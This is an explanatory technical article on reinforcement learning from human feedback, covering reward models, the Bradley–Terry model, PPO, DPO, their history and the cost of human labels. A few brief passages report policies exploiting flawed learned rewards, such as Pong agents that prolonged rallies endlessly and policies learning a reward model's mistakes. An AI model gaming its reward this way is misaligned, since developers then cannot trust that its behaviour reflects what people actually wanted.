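# Why RLHF trains a reward model before optimising the policy

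## How preferences become a trained model, with and without a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Before RLHF, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. The developer then usually fine-tunes it on responses that people have written, so that it follows instructions. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. But good written responses are expensive, and for qualities like tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct response to copy, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In RLHF, people pick the better of two responses, which is easier than writing one.

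The usual recipe first trains a second network, the reward model, on those picks so that it can score any response. The language model then trains against the scores. The standard example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model, and 31,000 without human labels for the last stage. Labellers preferred the result to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. Newer methods fit the language model directly to the same kind of picks, so the reward model is not strictly necessary.

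### Policies and preference pairs

In reinforcement learning, the thing being trained is called the policy. *Training Overview*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible response. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a prompt had only three possible responses, a policy might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training would change those probabilities. The reference policy is the model as it was before this stage, usually just after supervised fine-tuning. Developers freeze a copy of it to measure how far the trained policy has moved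 from it.

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking which one somebody preferred. The label is purely relative, so a pair can be useful even when both responses are wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*. Labelling teams often collect more than a single choice at a time. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. Other teams have used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", then kept only which response was preferred.

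Asking labellers to compare outputs, rather than mark each one out of ten, avoids the problem that one labeller's 7 is another's 5. When OpenAI researchers tried asking for scores, people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained numbers, according to a footnote in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The footnote adds that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as numbers would have been. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used video games and simulated robots, also reports that comparisons were easier for people in some domains and no less useful for learning.

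People still disagree when they compare responses. The InstructGPT labellers agreed about 73% of the time on which response was better. Ziegler and his co-authors, choosing the best of four responses, agreed among themselves about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Any training method that uses these labels therefore has to treat them as noisy evidence.

### From comparisons to scores

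The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the usual way to handle that noise. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score gap. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Under this assumption, if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, people prefer A to C about 88% of the time, even if no one has compared the two. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

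When the gap is large, the formula predicts the labeller's choice with near-certainty (over 99% at a gap of 5), but people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%. The plain formula is more common for language models.

Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For a pair in which people chose response w and rejected response l, the loss is

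loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l))

where σ is the logistic function, and training minimises the average of this over all the pairs. Suppose the reward model currently scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one. It has given the actual outcome a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The pressure to widen the gap equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, so a pair that it already orders confidently has little effect, while a confident mistake has a lot.

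Each label records only which response the labeller preferred, but the trained scores also reflect how strong the preference is. If labellers split 73 to 27 over a pair of responses, the average loss is lowest when the two scores differ by about 1. Most pairs get only one label or a few, so the network has to estimate the strength from labels on similar pairs.

Comparisons determine these scores only up to a constant for each prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding 10 to the score of every response to that prompt does not change the gaps, the predicted probabilities or the loss. The constant can differ between prompts, so a score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a tax answer doesn't show that the poem is better. Developers usually set the constant by some convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labellers' own written responses averaged zero.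 Comparisons do constrain the scale of the scores, because doubling them all would turn a 73% prediction into an 88% one and change how well the predictions fit the data.

The network that produces the scores is a language model with a different last layer. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, computes a list of numbers at each position to represent the text so far, 1,280 numbers in its large version. Its final layer converts that list into one value for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and those values become probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, a developer replaces this layer with one that has a single output, a weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers. The prompt and response go in together, and the weighted sum at the final token is the score. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes this common design. The reward model starts with what the language model had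 learned about text, and training then adjusts the weights throughout the network, including the new layer.

The reward model can be smaller than the policy it scores. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computing and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable. To test how well such models predict people's preferences, they split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% for the others. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other, about 73%.

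### From scores to a policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious aim is a policy whose responses score highly. On its own that aim is dangerous, since the scores are estimates, and they are least reliable on responses unlike any that people compared. RLHF therefore maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference policy, x for the prompt and y for a response:

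objective = average of r(x, y) − β × average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Both averages are over responses drawn from π. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that were improbable under π₀. The number β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty: it keeps some variety in the responses, and it holds the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, qualities they had not asked labellers to judge.

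This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, take the reference policy and reweight each response by exp(reward/β). The proof is short. Substituting the formula for π⋆ into the objective turns it into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π⋆. The first term does not depend on π. The second is never negative and vanishes only when π equals π⋆, so π⋆ wins.

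Take the prompt with three possible responses again, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and set β to 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Best policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 | 0.074 | 0.04 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.733, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. The expected reward rises from 0.30 to 0.74, with a KL penalty of 0.19, so the objective is 0.55. A policy that always gave response A would get the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.69, leaving 0.31, barely above the 0.30 for no training. Halving β to 0.5 weakens the penalty and moves the best policy's probabilities to about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Adding 10 to all three rewards doesn't change the best policy, because the extra factor cancels in the division. The best policy therefore doesn't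 depend on the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves this in general.

With three responses, this takes about a minute to calculate by hand. With real text, direct calculation is infeasible because Z(x) sums over every possible response, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows more than 10^350 different texts of 75 tokens. On a simple test task, Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the ideal by drawing many samples from the reference policy and reweighting them. Their trained policies still fell well short of it after 2 million sampled responses, though longer training closed most of the gap. For larger departures from the reference policy, even the estimate required too much computation.

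### Two ways to train the policy

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) approaches the best policy by trial and error. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. Another network, the value model, estimates what score to expect at each point in a response. The update makes a response's tokens more probable where it did better than expected and less probable where it did worse. PPO also limits each step. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further in that direction brings no more gain. The cycle then repeats with new responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, counts four models in this process: the policy, reference policy, reward model and value model. PPO needs a score for every response it samples, and those responses do not exist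 until the policy writes them, so labels collected beforehand cannot cover them. Ziegler and colleagues' policies went through 2 million responses in training, against at most 60,000 human labels. In standard RLHF, the reward model supplies the remaining scores.

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) from the formula for the best policy. DPO scores a response using the policy itself. This score, called the implicit reward, is β times the log of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. DPO uses the implicit reward in the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a reward model's score. It can therefore train the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

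In the three-response example, the implicit rewards of the best policy are 0.45, −0.55 and −1.55. Each is the original reward minus 0.55, so adjacent rewards still differ by 1.

### What "skipping the reward model" can mean

Moving from PPO to DPO changes three parts of training, so "skipping the reward model" is an incomplete description. The reward can be explicit, in a separate network, or implicit in the policy. The training responses can be online, freshly sampled from the current policy, or offline, collected beforehand. The update can use reinforcement learning, which raises or lowers the probability of a response according to its score, or a contrastive loss, which widens the margin between a chosen response and a rejected one. These choices are largely independent, and other combinations are in use.

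| Method | Reward | Responses | Update to the policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Explicit | Online | Reinforcement learning |
| Offline DPO | Implicit | Offline | Contrastive loss |
| Online DPO | Implicit, plus a judge to label new pairs | Online | Contrastive loss |
| Best-of-n sampling | Explicit | Fresh, from a policy that stays fixed | None |

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but draws new pairs of responses from the current policy during training. A person, another language model or a reward model can judge which response in each new pair is better. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Lambert, describes a variant called D2PO that uses a reward model. D2PO therefore brings back the component DPO was meant to avoid, using it to label pairs where PPO would use its scores.

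Best-of-n sampling keeps the reward model but skips training the policy. The policy writes n responses, and the user gets the one that the reward model scores highest. In the three-response example, best-of-2 sampling from the reference policy returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.75, 0.21 and 0.04, close to the 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04 of the best policy at β = 1. It requires extra computation at inference, because the system must generate and score two responses for every request.

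The word "online" has a second meaning. Ziegler and colleagues call a run online when people keep labelling responses from the changing policy and the reward model is repeatedly retrained on the new labels. In their offline runs, they trained the reward model once, on labels for the original model's responses, but PPO still sampled fresh responses throughout, so both kinds of run are online by the definition in the table. InstructGPT was between the two, because most of its comparisons came from supervised models but some came from policies already trained with PPO.

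PPO and offline DPO differ in every column of the table. If one beats the other in an experiment, the result alone can't show whether the cause was the separate reward model, the fresh samples, or the form of the update. Online DPO helps separate these causes because it uses a contrastive loss, like offline DPO, and fresh samples, like PPO.

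## The original case: a reward model makes scarce human judgement go further

Researchers working on robots and video games introduced the separate reward model before it was used for chatbots. They needed it because reinforcement learning requires far more scores than people can supply.

### Learning from human judgement before 2017

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward, such as a game's points or a robot's forward speed, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) gives the example of swarm robotics, where the goal belongs to the whole group and no single robot has an obvious reward. An expert who can neither write the reward nor demonstrate the behaviour can still watch two attempts and pick the better one.

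The same three researchers had already turned such rankings into a utility function in 2011. The function scored whole trajectories, which are full records of single attempts. The robot made an attempt, the expert ranked it against the best so far, and the program refitted the utility and looked for a policy that should score higher. APRIL kept this loop but chose more carefully which attempt to show next, so that each ranking gave more information. Its two test problems were small simulations, driving a car up a hill and setting the dose of a cancer drug, with a simple rule standing in for the expert. On both, after about 15 rankings, it matched a method that started from an expert's demonstration.

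APRIL learned the expert's utility from descriptions of behaviour (the share of time spent in each kind of situation) and used the policy's weights only to generate that behaviour. This choice bears on the later argument about DPO. The policies were small neural networks, with 37 adjustable weights for the car and 397 for the drug, but Akrour and colleagues report that earlier experiments in learning which weight settings the expert liked had failed. The expert cares only about what a robot does, and a tiny change in the weights can make it turn left at an obstacle instead of right, which changes everything that follows.

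Other groups learned different things from similar feedback. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) learned a policy. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, their method assumes that people prefer behaviour close to some unknown target policy and estimates that target by Bayesian inference. The estimated policy is then used directly, without reinforcement learning. This is probably the early method closest to DPO, since a policy defines the reward.

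Cheng, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and Park (2011) learned a ranking of actions. Their program tries each action in a given state, follows the current policy to the end, and ranks the actions by outcome. The same researchers published a formal framework for learning from preferences in 2012. Knox and Stone introduced TAMER in 2009. It learned a reward function from a human trainer's feedback, on tasks simple enough for a policy to master quickly.

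In some other systems, the policy learned only during episodes when a trainer gave feedback. Christiano and colleagues point out that this cannot work for an Atari game, where learning a good policy takes thousands of hours of play.

### A reward model that learns alongside the policy

If human feedback were used directly as the reward, someone would have to watch everything the policy did. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to cut the amount of feedback by several orders of magnitude. They also wanted a method that untrained labellers could use and that worked for behaviour people can recognise but can't demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with many joints and a non-human shape.

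Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to increase the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from this behaviour and sends them to a person, who compares them.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, and its new predictions go back to the first process.

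Each clip lasts one to two seconds. Labellers took three to five seconds on average to choose one clip, call it a tie, or say that the two were impossible to compare. The reward model gives a reward to every time step, and the Bradley–Terry formula compares the two clips' totals, so one answer about a pair of Atari clips helps to set the reward for 50 steps. Clip length was a compromise, because the model learned more per comparison from longer clips but less per frame. With very short clips, labellers spent most of their time working out what was happening.

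To avoid wasting people's time on uninformative pairs, the team trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent people the ones on which the models' predictions differed most. The reward was the average of the three models' normalised outputs. Selecting pairs this way had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random.

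On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Policies trained with 1,400 labels from a simulated labeller did slightly better than those trained with the true reward. The authors suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to success.

Atari was harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies learned a good deal on most of the seven games but often fell short of policies trained on the game's own score. On Qbert the policy never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human comparisons did better than the one trained on the score. An untrained policy drives at random and rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn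 from, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

The team also taught behaviours for which no reward existed, labelling the comparisons themselves. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. A policy in Enduro learned to drive level with the other cars instead of passing them, using about 1,300 comparisons.

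Christiano and colleagues say that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions, and that the reward model cut the need for human interaction roughly a thousandfold. The Atari settings allow a rough check. A run lasted 50 million time steps, or about 930 hours of play. The labellers saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, which is 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the total. The reduction is about 180-fold measured by footage watched and about 9,000-fold measured by time steps per label, so the claimed figure falls between the two.

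At that point labour and computing cost about the same. A day's training on a rented machine cost about $25, and 5,000 labels, which took five hours to produce, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The authors concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit.

### What happened when the labelling stopped early

The team then removed parts of the system one at a time. In one of these ablations, they trained the reward model on the same total number of labels but collected them all at the start of training. This version did badly because the changing policy reached situations that the early clips had not shown, where the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots forever. The team concluded that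 human feedback has to continue while the policy learns.

Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy together, after briefly training the reward model alone, so reward modelling did not begin as a separate stage before policy training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of all the comparisons showed an untrained policy. On the Atari games, 500 comparisons did, and the reward model trained on them before the policy began to learn. From then on, new labels kept arriving at a decreasing rate, and the Atari reward model used only the latest 3,000 labels.

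The labels in these ablations came from a simulated labeller that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, which is a favourable case. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested two leading methods, including the 2017 method rebuilt with PPO, on simulated labellers with various faults. They used simulation because real people would have been too slow for comparing many algorithms. Both methods often performed poorly when labellers made mistakes, even at a rate of one in ten.

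Both methods still alternated between learning the reward and learning the policy. Every time the reward model changes, the stronger method, PEBBLE, also uses it to rescore all of the policy's past experience, then learns from that experience again. If a person were the only source of reward, they would have to watch it all a second time.

### How the reward model came to be trained first

The 2017 system also used algorithms other than PPO: A2C for Atari and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, for the robots. The researchers chose this family of algorithms because they expected it to cope with a reward that keeps changing.

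RLHF began using PPO when it was applied to language models. Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model before starting PPO, and in their online runs they retrained it 19 times as new labels arrived. For changing the style of a text, 5,000 labels collected at the start worked just as well. For summarisation, they thought it was important to keep collecting labels, but found this painful. Labelling, reward training and PPO all ran inside one distributed system, and a bug in any of them stopped everything. By the time the team could tell that a labeller was careless, they might already have trained the reward model on that person's labels.

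To fix this, they worked in batches: they collected labels, trained the reward model, froze it, ran PPO, then collected labels on the new policy and repeated the process. Engineering convenience is therefore a big reason the reward model is usually trained before the policy. This order let the team inspect and debug each part separately.

Ziegler and colleagues also tried using a single network with two outputs, one for writing and one for scoring. This would have saved computation, and they hoped it would keep the scorer strong enough that the policy could not exploit it. Several attempts failed because there was far less data for scoring than for writing. To keep scoring well, the network had to train on the same labels many times, and it overfitted to them.

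Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, adopted batch labelling. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and went through four generations of reward model, each trained on all the labels collected so far. The last was trained on 64,832 comparisons, and each main PPO run then sampled 1 million summaries. They still alternated between labelling and policy training, as in the 2017 work, but more slowly. By the paper's breakdown of its data, about 23% of the comparisons included a summary from a policy that PPO had already trained against an earlier reward model.

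The results strongly supported the method. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to those written by the posts' own authors 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training.

InstructGPT followed the same order. Its labellers' rankings yielded roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, but these contain less information than that many independent comparisons would, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over the data, so they put all the pairs from each prompt into the same training step.

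| Run | Human judgements | Policy's experience | Experience per judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atari games, 2017 | 5,500 | 50 million time steps | about 9,000 |
| Text style, 2019 | 5,000 | 2 million responses | 400 |
| Summaries, 2019 | 60,000 | 2 million responses | 33 |
| Summaries, 2020 | 64,832 | 1 million responses | 15 |

The first row isn't comparable with the others because a time step in a video game is much smaller than a whole response. Among the language runs, the ratio fell from 400 to 15. The thousandfold saving in human judgement was on Atari, and the reward model's saving on summaries was much smaller.

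### What it would cost to ask a person every time

Instead of training a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues could have asked a person to score each of the million summaries in a PPO run. They say that their comparisons took thousands of labeller hours. If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took nearly two minutes or more. At one minute per summary, scoring a million summaries would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person, and would cost about $120,000 at the US minimum wage.

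A hundred labellers could finish the labelling in about a month of working days, but training would have to pause after every batch of 256 or 512 summaries while they judged it.

That is expensive but possible for one run, and research takes many. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies of two sizes and, in a separate experiment, varied the KL penalty to see how far they could optimise against a reward model before its scores became misleading. Each policy writes different summaries, so without a reward model each would need its own million judgements. With a reward model, the same comparisons serve all the policies, so the 15 in the table underestimates the saving.

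PPO needs a number for each response, and people's ratings are inconsistent as well as expensive. Ziegler and colleagues first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but these also drifted during training because labellers got used to whatever the policy was writing at the time. A frozen reward model applies the same standard throughout training.

A reward model also averages out some of the noise in human labels. In the Reddit data, a majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeller. Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one label for most pairs, to cover as many pairs as possible, and relied on the reward model to learn what similar pairs had in common. Doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, less than the 1.8 points from doubling the model's size.

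Ziegler and colleagues ran the most direct test of the labour argument, using a program that rates how positive a text sounds in place of a human judge. Because they knew the true reward, they could train one policy on it directly and others on reward models fitted to a limited number of the program's choices. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, the reward model worked nearly as well as the true reward. Unlike human judges, the program was always consistent, so this result is a best case.

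### One scorer, several uses

A reward model can score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. Stiennon and colleagues had 123,169 posts with human-written summaries good enough for supervised training. PPO didn't require such summaries, so the team could use a larger set of 287,790 posts, minus about 5% held back for testing. In InstructGPT's last stage, the unlabelled prompts came from customers' use of an earlier model. A method that fits the policy to a fixed set of labelled pairs can't learn from such prompts until a person or a model labels responses to them.

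The reward model is also useful outside PPO. Stiennon and colleagues used theirs for best-of-n sampling, with n up to 512, and sent some of the winning summaries to labellers to produce new training data. They also used it to check their data cleaning, which had discarded human-written summaries by crude rules, such as length. The reward model scored the discarded summaries more than 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means a 62% chance that people would prefer a typical kept summary to a typical discarded one.

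The reward model was also useful for evaluating summaries. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. When comparing two summaries from a policy trained on human feedback, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model even more widely. They chose among versions of the supervised model by reward model score, having found that it predicted people's preferences better than the usual validation loss did. They trained policies of every size with the same reward model and initialised PPO's value model from its weights. When two of the authors held a contest to write the best introductory prompt for GPT-3, they used the reward model to pick the winner.

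A reward model can also be used without PPO. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's scores to calculate how probable each of a few candidate responses should be, then trains the policy to match those probabilities.

A reward model reduces the human judgement needed for training, but it is a poor measure of how well the training went, because a policy trained hard against it may have learned its mistakes. Both OpenAI teams used human evaluations for their main results.

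### When AI models do the labelling

The argument so far depends on human judgement being scarce. A developer can now have a strong language model compare responses on demand and in almost any quantity. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000, with the data typically delivered over six weeks. Many teams new to RLHF avoid the expense by using AI labels or an off-the-shelf reward model. It is not publicly known how far the leading developers have moved in that direction.

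When labels are cheap, the reward model can limit how good the policy becomes. *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (2024) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to judge summaries, then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on its judgements. Training directly on the judgements with DPO produced much better summaries than using PPO with a reward model. The researchers' likely explanation is that the reward model, also built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, struggled to reduce judgements about several aspects of quality to one score. If so, PPO relied on a poor approximation of the 70-billion-parameter model's judgements, even though that model was available to judge summaries itself. The experiment can't confirm this, because DPO and PPO differ in other ways too and the two runs had different set-ups.

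Part of the original case still holds, because PPO still needs a million scores per run, produced on demand. But they no longer have to come from a network trained on human comparisons, because the strong model can score the responses itself. A small reward model may still be worth training if a million calls to the strong model cost too much, but it would then save computing, not labour. The other benefits don't depend on a trained reward model either, since any judge that can score new text can make unlabelled prompts usable, pick the best of n responses and filter data.

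The labour argument still mostly holds where AI labels are a poor substitute for human ones, for instance when a developer wants to know what people prefer rather than what a model predicts they will prefer. Human labels remain expensive in such cases, and a reward model trained on them can score far more responses than people could read. However, according to Lambert, preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a close relative, so a new model needs new comparisons. He notes that Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection.

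## The case that the reward model is redundant

DPO samples no new responses during training, so it needs no reward model to score them. Rafailov and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, fitting the policy directly to the preference pairs gives the same policy as training a reward model and then optimising against it perfectly, which makes the reward model redundant when those assumptions hold.

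### Deriving DPO line by line

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, which lets us leave x out of the notation, it is

π⋆(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula was known before DPO, but Z made it impractical for text. Rafailov and colleagues used it in the other direction. Instead of calculating the best policy from a reward, they wrote the reward in terms of its best policy. Taking logs of both sides and rearranging gives

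r(y) = β log(π⋆(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

The first term is the implicit reward. The second depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it is the same for both members of a preference pair. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards, and there it cancels:

r(w) − r(l) = β log(π⋆(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π⋆(l) / π₀(l))

Nobody knows π⋆, so the last step puts the policy in training in its place and inserts the difference into the reward model's loss:

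DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l)))

This loss is easy to compute from four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the frozen reference policy. Lambert points out that a developer can calculate the reference values once, before training starts.

In the example with three responses, the best policy's implicit rewards were each 0.55 below the true ones. This matches the algebra, because β log Z is 0.55 when β is 1 and Z is 1.733.

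Comparisons leave the rewards for each prompt undetermined up to an added constant, but the policy's probabilities have to add up to 1, which determines the constant. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among reward functions that differ only by such constants, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. The proof requires β to be positive and the reference policy to give every response some probability, which language models normally do. It also assumes the policy can be any distribution, but a real network can't represent every distribution.

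DPO therefore still learns a reward, as Lambert stresses. The subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". If the argument works, DPO makes only the separate reward network redundant.

Because of the cancellation, DPO also does not need to estimate or remove a constant in the rewards. In PPO, a large constant makes the updates noisy, although it does not change the best policy. PPO trains a value model partly to estimate and remove this constant, and some earlier systems instead subtracted the score of a human-written response.

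### What training does to the two responses

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has predicted odds of 50:50. The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β × σ(r̂(l) − r̂(w)) × [∇ log π(w) − ∇ log π(l)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward and ∇ log π(w) is the change to the network's weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of w. Training moves against the gradient. It pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with equal force.

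The σ term weights each pair by how wrong its current scores are, just as in training a reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weighting matters when they tried a simpler method that raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the other's without it. On summaries, that method produced gibberish, including one response that was mostly the word "when" repeated.

The loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so the chosen response does not have to become more probable. The push to raise its probability and the push to lower the rejected one's act on the same weights, and responses to the same prompt often share many words. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities tend to fall, and the rejected response's falls further.

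Suppose the only labels in the example compare A with B, and people prefer A 73% of the time. The ideal policy, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.04, minimises the loss on those labels. A policy with probabilities of 0.40, 0.09 and 0.51 does so about equally well, yet it produces C, the worst response, more than half the time. Labels involving C would rule out the second policy. A separate reward model would have no labels for C either, and would have to extrapolate C's score from A and B.

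Even when the gap moves the right way, the policy may favour the rejected response. If the reference policy makes it six times as probable as the chosen one, a gap of 1 at β = 1 only reduces the ratio to 2.2. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore measure how often training shifts the balance within a pair towards the response that people prefer, which is a narrower measure than response quality. They show that DPO's loss limits how far this accuracy can fall below its best. If the average loss is within 0.01 of its lowest possible value, the shortfall is at most 14 percentage points.

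### A reward model cannot add information

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general argument for skipping the reward model, which doesn't depend on the details of DPO. The argument is based on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data can't make it more informative about its source. In RLHF, the policy learns about people's preferences only through the reward model, which can lose information contained in the labels but can't add any.

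Sampling from the policy doesn't add information about human preferences either. Each preference label carries at most one bit, so the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues used contain at most about 8 kilobytes of information about what people prefer. PPO then sampled a million summaries, but their scores came from a reward model trained on those same comparisons. Swamy and colleagues add that someone with enough computing power could calculate the best policy for a fixed reward model without sampling.

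This argument is correct when both routes start with the same information, but they often don't. A reward model can use information from extra labels, or, if it is built on a larger language model than the policy, from that model's earlier training.

The inequality also doesn't account for the work of extracting information. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so writing them next to it adds no information, but it saves work for anyone who needs them. A reward model could help in the same way, by putting the information in the labels into a form that is easier to learn from.

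### When both routes lead to the same policy

The data processing inequality doesn't tell us how much a reward model loses in practice. Swamy and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting it loses nothing. Their first theorem leaves out the reference policy, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness and sets β to 1. It assumes two things:

- The reward model and the policy have matching classes. Any scores that the reward network can produce are the log-probabilities of some policy that the policy network can represent, and the reverse.
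- Optimisation is exact, so every stage of training reaches the best solution available to it.

In the proof, the direct method finds the policy whose log-probabilities, used as scores, best fit the labels. Reward modelling minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so it finds the same scores. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy proportional to exp(score). Because the scores are already the log-probabilities of a policy, exp(score) is that policy, and reinforcement learning produces the same policy as the direct method.

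With a reference policy, the theorem applies to DPO and ordinary RLHF. It then also assumes realisability, which means that the network can represent the policies that would fit the labels best if any policy were allowed, both for the loss that includes the reference policy and for the loss that omits it.

The theorems hold however many preference pairs there are and however few kinds of response they include. They also hold when people don't behave as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, because both routes then fit the same wrong formula and produce the same error.

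The classes may not match, even though developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network. A reward model produces one score after processing the whole response, while an implicit reward is a sum of terms for each token, so two networks with nearly the same design can still differ in which scores they can represent or easily learn. The classes clearly did not match in InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than its largest policy.

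Swamy and colleagues prove a related result about a method called SPIN, without any assumption about classes. SPIN treats human-written responses as chosen and the policy's own fresh samples as rejected. In a simple version, the average update is identical to that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning because the rejected samples cancel out. A policy's probabilities always add up to 1, so pushing down responses in proportion to how often the policy produces them has no overall effect.

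In their own experiments, though, training with a reward model and fresh samples beat offline DPO, so at least one of the assumptions must fail in practice.

Skipping the reward model also arguably removes a source of error. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as relying on two approximations. RLHF replaces comparisons with scores, and it relies on a reward model trained on one set of responses to score the different ones that the policy produces. DPO keeps the first approximation but drops the second.

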